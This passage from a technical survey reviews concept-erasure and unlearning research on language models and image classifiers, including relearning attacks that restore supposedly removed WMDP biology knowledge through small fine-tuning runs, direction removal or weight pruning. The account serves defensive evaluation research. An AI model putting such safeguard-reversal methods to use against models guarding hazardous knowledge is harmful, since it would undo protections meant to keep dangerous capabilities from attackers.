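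The 2020 experiments used INLP, which removed hundreds of directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of those experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the class mean to the mean of all the other classes. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word when that word was visible in the input. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

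| Erasure | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

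With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine part of speech, so those two results give no evidence that BERT uses either property. INLP applied 779 and 765 projections to hidden states with only 768 dimensions. With LEACE and mean projection, which removed 12 to 45 directions, erasing the property always did more damage than the random control.

The more precise erasers also had much smaller effects. In the original study, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points. In the repetition, it lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP and only 4 with LEACE. The property matters somewhat more when BERT has to guess a hidden word. LEACE lowered accuracy on that task from 57.0% to 50.4%.

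The damage was mostly to grammatical words. After INLP removed coarse part of speech in the 2020 study, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in the sentences the researchers inspected. This is good evidence that the erasure affected what it should, since a model that no longer distinguished word classes would make such mistakes.

The control that gives the labels back to the model is less strict than it seems, because retraining the output layer can apparently repair damage that has nothing to do with the property. After LEACE, the labels raised accuracy to almost 97% for all three properties. This is a full recovery, since the same extra inputs and training had raised the unedited model by 3 to 4 points in the original study. But coarse part of speech also recovered to 96.6% after INLP, which had done five times as much damage as LEACE.

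Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run on one model. They did not reproduce the original 2020 finding for fine part of speech. The random control left accuracy at 56% in the original experiment but lowered it to 5% in theirs.

### Training image classifiers on erased data

The later layers of a language model learned their task before the erasure. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, instead studied networks that learn from erased data. They edited the pixels of images so that simple statistics no longer revealed the class, then trained classifiers from scratch. Earlier research suggested that networks first learn from simple statistics such as means and covariances, so removing class information from these should slow learning.

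Quadratic erasure gives every class of images the same mean and covariance matrix. Quirke and Belrose proved that no quadratic probe (one that uses weighted sums of the coordinates and their pairwise products) can then achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. The converse also holds for cross-entropy, as it does for the theorem about linear probes.

QLEACE gives all classes the same mean and covariance, chosen to require the smallest average edit, and uses a separate affine map for each class. In the earlier example, a coordinate has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. QLEACE gives both classes a standard deviation of 2 by doubling the values in the first class and multiplying those in the second by two thirds.

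Quirke and Belrose measured how hard the edited images were to learn by training on increasingly large subsets of the data and computing the area under the validation loss curve. The table gives this measure for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after rescaling every pixel to mean 0 and variance 1. Higher values mean slower learning.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free version | Gradient-based version |
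|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 | 5.37 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 | 9.29 |

LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss for all the networks across three datasets. On the rescaled images, the slowdown was 10% to 19% for three of the networks but only 2% for ConvNeXt V2, which is within the variation between runs. The networks still learned to classify the images, so the class was recoverable even though no linear probe could predict it from the pixels.

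### How quadratic erasure backfired

QLEACE slowed learning in the two simpler networks more than LEACE did, but eventually made the images much easier for ConvNeXt V2. Both modern networks in the table, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2, at first learned more slowly from QLEACE images than from any others. After about 16 passes over the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring.

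Backfiring happens because QLEACE treats each class differently. Pixel values lie within fixed limits. Suppose the coordinate in the example above always lies between −6 and 6 in both classes. After the edit, it lies between −12 and 12 in one class and between −4 and 4 in the other. The standard deviations are now equal, but a value of 10 can come only from the first class. With thousands of pixels, each class acquires its own region of possible images, which a sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognise. Oracle LEACE can leave similar traces for the same reason.

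Two variants were meant to avoid the problem. The label-free version applies LEACE and then removes the directions in which the classes' variances differ most. Because it uses the same map for every image, it cannot add information about the class, but it leaves some of the quadratic signal, and in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing those directions also acts as data augmentation, which helps networks learn. The gradient-based version adjusts the images directly until their class statistics nearly match. It did not backfire, but it produces no map to apply to new images. The paper's conclusion attributes backfiring to all the quadratic methods, although its results describe it only for QLEACE.

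### From images to language models

Belrose and colleagues suggest building concept scrubbing into the training of language models, but they do not know whether a model would get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. The image experiments make this a realistic concern, because the classifiers learned from nonlinear traces in every case.

Unlearning usually edits a model whose later layers have already finished training. Unless someone changes the weights after unlearning, those layers don't get 16 passes through the data to learn a new signal. The image results are therefore not evidence that QLEACE would backfire inside a frozen language model.

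QLEACE would be hard to use there. It needs the class of every input it edits, and the class of a new question is usually unknown. It also needs a full-rank covariance matrix for each class, which requires more hidden states per class than there are dimensions. TOFU's forget sets have far too few questions for that.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use in its predictions. Elazar and colleagues could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for a constant guess, but removing this property left BERT's word prediction unchanged. In the astronomy model, a galaxy's spatial extent was easiest to read from one attention head (each layer has 12 of these units working in parallel), but switching that head off changed the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002. Switching off the head where spatial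 extent was hardest to read lowered the R² by 0.052, far more than switching off any other head in that layer, so an audit that relied on probes would have picked the wrong head.

A model may still use a property even if erasing it has no effect, because the information may also exist elsewhere. The astronomy model does use spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556. But the other 11 heads together encoded spatial extent as well as the best head did, so the model lost little without that head.

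A drop in performance after an erasure does not prove that the model used the erased property. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions along one line. LEACE made B undetectable but also more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044. The networks do not need B to work out A, but the two features share a direction, so removing one removes the other. Giving the network B's true value would not restore A, so the control with correct labels could detect this damage if it did not also retrain the output layer.

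Some researchers change a property instead of removing it, for example by making the hidden state of a singular noun resemble that of a plural one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) finds that such replacements are more complete and reliable than removal. This is probably because an erased hidden state lies between the classes, where ordinary text rarely puts it, whereas the later layers often process the hidden states of plural nouns.

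The properties erased in these experiments are also broader than the targets of unlearning. Part of speech affects the prediction of almost every word, so removing it raises the average loss over millions of tokens. One author's birthplace affects very few predictions, so removing it would not noticeably change that average. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts. For facts, such a test would have to scrub the answer at every layer and then ask the model the relevant questions in many different wordings.

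## Whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Unlearning can keep a fact out of the hidden states, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, without removing it from the weights. Relearning tests check whether the fact is still in the weights, and their results have been much less encouraging than those from most probes.

### How a fact can stay in the weights but out of the hidden states

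Suppose one unit in a middle layer stores the fact that a person was born in Vienna. It computes max(0, k · x − 2), where x is the hidden state entering the layer and k is a list of weights that responds to the person's name. The layer multiplies the result by a vector v that stands for Vienna and adds the product to the hidden state. If k · x is 3 for prompts about this person, the result is 1, so the layer adds v and a probe can find the city.

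Now suppose unlearning changes an earlier layer so that it adds a vector s, with k · s = −2, to the hidden state whenever a prompt concerns someone in the forget set. The unit's input falls from 3 to 1, its output is 0, and Vienna never enters the hidden state. No probe at a later layer can decode Vienna, however powerful it is, even though k and v are unchanged.

If s switches off 1,000 units that each store a different fact, shrinking s to a quarter of its length brings all 1,000 facts halfway back. Fine-tuning on text that contains none of the facts can still shrink s, because s also disturbs other computations in later layers. Any text that weakly triggers s will push the weights towards a smaller s. A model that never had the facts would need text stating each one to learn them.

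RMU probably works in a similar way, since it pushes the hidden states of all forget-set text towards a single random vector.

### An RMU model after ten training samples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They also made an NPO version and one trained to refuse hazardous questions, the usual way to make a chatbot safe. The original Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

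| Accuracy on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The logit lens here compares only the scores of the letters A to D. It stayed close to chance at every layer of the RMU model, so by this measure RMU removed the knowledge from the hidden states best. RMU was also the easiest to reverse. Fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set brought back almost all of the lost accuracy, and 1,000 samples restored it fully in all three models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points.

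The model can't have learned the answers from ten samples, because the rise in accuracy from 29.9% to 61.6% is about 400 more correct answers and the retain set does not overlap with the forget set. Łucki and colleagues call the samples unrelated, although the retain set includes general biology, a neighbouring subject.

Two of their other tests involved no training. Removing one direction per layer from the RMU model's hidden states raised its accuracy to 64.7%, and deleting 0.9% of its weights raised it to 54.0%. They used the original model to help find the directions, but one direction per layer, the same for every question, cannot encode hundreds of separate answers. The first test brought information back with a linear projection, the operation that INLP and LEACE use to hide information, because the direction it removed contained RMU's disturbance.

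The hidden states may have retained more of the knowledge than the logit lens suggests, since the generative probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered a good deal from an RMU model. NPO resisted small amounts of fine-tuning better than RMU did, but it had lowered MMLU accuracy by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also reports that common gradient-based unlearning methods are vulnerable to fine-tuning on benign public information. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares methods on several newer models and finds that relearning restores the most knowledge after the methods that had the best results beforehand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text does not always restore knowledge, though. In a small test model edited by Rupa and Andy, one training step on a secret restored it, but 50 steps on background text left the secret's probability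 below 0.003.

A rise in accuracy can also come from repairing a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that after gradient ascent had ruined Zephyr-7B in general, relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by about 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. Three similarly ruined versions of Llama-3.1-8B stayed ruined and recovered at most about one point.

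### Separating recovery from relearning

Many relearning tests fine-tune a model on the forget set and then test it on the same material. *BLADE* (2026), for example, presents a method that leaks almost nothing on TOFU before relearning but leaks more after one pass over the forget set. A model that had never seen TOFU's invented authors would also learn something from that pass, so the increase does not show how much knowledge remained in the weights.

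*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines what it means to remove a fact from a model's weights. Suppose unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. The resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from those we would have if the true year had been 1949 and the training data had said so. Formally, removal is complete when the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where Y is the answer, treated as random, θ is the weights after training, and U is the unlearning process.

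This definition avoids a problem with measuring information in hidden states. Hidden states that distinguish a person's name also determine the person's birthplace, even if the model never learned it. The weights of such a model would be the same wherever the person had been born.

Nobody can train a model on every possible version of history, so Deeb and Roger estimate the information with an experiment:

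1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts, a set called T (628 questions).
4. Measure accuracy on the remaining fifth, called V (157 questions).

T contains no information about V, so fine-tuning on T cannot teach the answers to V. Fine-tuning can still undo a disturbance that suppresses the answers to both sets, like the vector s in the example. If accuracy on V rises far above chance, the answers must already have been in the weights. Kaleem's relearning test uses the same logic.

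They tested Llama 3 with eight billion weights after three kinds of unlearning: gradient ascent with training on the retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. To measure how much knowledge returned, they divided accuracy on V after fine-tuning by the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning. For facts the model learned in its original training, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

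The recovery rate counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean 57% accuracy after fine-tuning, which is still about 80% of the original margin above the 25% expected from guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered the forgotten dates of historical events.

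They also checked that the test detects knowledge they knew to be present. They taught a model random birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen, then unlearned some of the birthdays with the lower half frozen. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on T raised it to 83%.

### Facts that fine-tuning put there

Random birthdays gave a different result when unlearning could change the whole model. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but with the other two methods it was below 35%. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, those models must have scored below 35% on V. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so unlearning seems to have removed nearly everything. (The untaught model probably beat 25% because the reported figure is the best over several settings.)

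Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is superficial and therefore easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but Kaleem's results suggest the same. Kaleem also taught the facts by fine-tuning, and the relearning gain was much clearer evidence of remaining knowledge after RMU than after NPO.

This weakens much of the evidence for training against probes, because the relearning scores for PARS come only from TOFU and MUSE, which both insert their target knowledge by fine-tuning. Testing PARS on knowledge from original training, with separate sets T and V, would be far more informative.

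The test can miss knowledge that is still in the model. If unlearning suppressed each fact with its own separate change, fine-tuning on T would undo only the changes for T, and V would stay hidden. A low score on V is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than a high score is that it was hidden. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming.

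### Dominant and minor components

In the example with the vector s, a single shared disturbance explains the recovery. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in real models. They recorded the outputs of the small neural network in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the outputs vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

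Unlearning mostly moved the outputs along the dominant components. For each component, Xiao and colleagues measured the recovery ratio, which is the share of the movement along it that relearning reversed. For example, if an output's position along a component was 5 originally, 1 after unlearning and 4.6 after relearning, the ratio is 3.6/4, or 90%. The ratio was often above 90% for dominant components and much lower for minor ones.

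They also derived an approximate formula for the ratio,

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has variance 100 and another has variance 1. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 3% of the change along the second, which would need 100 times as many steps to catch up. The derivation treats the model as linear in its weights and assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. Text from a neighbouring subject probably does, which may be why general biology was enough to restore the RMU model.

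Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean direction and the top few components from the outputs before computing the unlearning loss. The table shows its effect on WMDP biology, measured with the T and V design. The base method, MLP Breaking, trains each layer's small network to produce outputs perpendicular to its original ones. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from the gradients. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP and 65.1% on MMLU.

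| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

MCU on its own made almost no difference here, and nearly all the improvement came from CIR. The gains from MCU on this dataset were only a few points, and they disappeared when Xiao and colleagues removed two directions instead of eight. The score after fine-tuning was then 36.7%, worse than without MCU. The diagnosis may still be right, since CIR also avoids dominant directions. MCU helped more on the dates of historical events, where it lowered RMU's score after fine-tuning from 64.3% to 54.9%.

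### RepSelect

Sondej and Yang, who had also developed CIR, reached a similar diagnosis a month later with Mahdi in *RepSelect* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 directions in which forget-set activations vary most account for 36% of the variation on the retain set. They correspond to general words such as "virus" and "RNA", or even "the". Within the analysed directions, a simulated fine-tuning attack put 34% of its weight changes into these 50. Four standard unlearning methods put 33% to 41% there, so they were mostly changing what an attacker would change back. Such edits also damage the model's general abilities, because ordinary text uses the same directions.

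RepSelect computes the gradient that would make the model worse at the forget set, finds its strongest directions, and shrinks each in proportion to its strength before changing the weights. For three directions with strengths 10, 5 and 1, it keeps 10%, 20% and 100% of each. By default it does this only for the 512 strongest directions. Only about 6% of its weight changes fell in the 50 directions.

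The researchers tested three models on five datasets. They left out TOFU and MUSE because Deeb and Roger had found that testing on facts taught by fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for ten passes over related examples that did not overlap with the test set, then measured the average per-token probability of the unwanted answers. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five standard methods, with a median of 10.

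These ratios are large partly because the other methods achieved little. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary text had shifted by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO and RMU hardly lowered the answer probability on WMDP biology. RepSelect's absolute results vary by dataset. On WMDP biology, it lowered the answer probability in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.017, and relearning raised it only to 0.033. On a dataset of responses encouraging animal abuse, relearning raised the probability from 0.128 to 0.178, which is only about 13% below its value in the model without unlearning.

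Sondej and colleagues argue that even a 13% reduction matters because it compounds across tokens. If each token is 13% less likely, a 50-token answer has 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. The argument holds for long answers but not for a fact that takes one or two tokens, such as a year.

They also tried an attack designed around RepSelect, which concentrated its changes in the directions that RepSelect edits. This attack recovered less of the knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did. That is a good sign, but it is only one attack, designed by RepSelect's developers. They had also tuned every method's settings against the same fine-tuning attack used for scoring.

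### Models that never learned the material

The natural comparison for these results is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's biology forget set, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. They also trained a comparison model on the unfiltered data.

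The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the text that the filter was meant to exclude. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could resist. The filtered models can still learn, however, and the researchers say that their fine-tuning budget is not very large in absolute terms. An attacker able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. The researchers expect that an attacker would find good data harder to obtain than computing time.

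Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if there was no knowledge to restore. The same fine-tuning quickly removed the protection from models trained with circuit breaking, which makes hidden states on harmful text perpendicular to the original model's.

These models also provide a pair with the same architecture, in which one had the knowledge and the other mostly did not. WMDP otherwise lacks such a pair, and running a generative probe on both models would supply the control missing from the earlier tests. The match is imperfect, because the filter removed some harmless text and probably missed some relevant text. Neither model is very capable, since the comparison model scored only about 50% on WMDP biology.

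*Deep Ignorance* also found that choosing the longest option answers 46% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so fine-tuning can raise accuracy well above 25% just by bringing back a preference for long answers. The 47.4% that NPO reached after five forget-set samples is therefore weak evidence of recovered knowledge, but RMU's 61.6% is too high for this preference alone to explain. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from T could also teach the preference. It can't help with the questions about historical dates, where all the options are years, and the recovery rate on those was also above 88%.

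The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences did when the models were also fine-tuned.

### Linear erasers and larger models

A limited search found no relearning test on WMDP, TOFU or MUSE of a model edited with INLP or LEACE. *LEACE* notes that much work remains to validate concept scrubbing.

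An eraser that runs alongside the model leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it brings the knowledge back without fine-tuning. Building the projection into the weights would destroy whatever the edited matrices held along the erased directions. Fine-tuning could then restore the knowledge only from the layers below, from tokens and directions that were not erased, or from new data. How much it could restore is an open question, and probably depends on how many directions erasing the chosen label removes.

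The closest available evidence comes from circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as an attempt to erase all linearly encoded information about harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid its effect. But circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its hidden states and doesn't guarantee that linear probes will fail, so this result is only a rough guide to how LEACE would respond to fine-tuning.

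Most of the models in these tests have between 7 and 9 billion weights, and the largest, in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, has 32 billion. The most detailed recovery results come from Zephyr-7B and Llama 3, released in 2023 and 2024. Larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make removal harder, but none of these studies tested a model close to the size of the leading systems of 2026.
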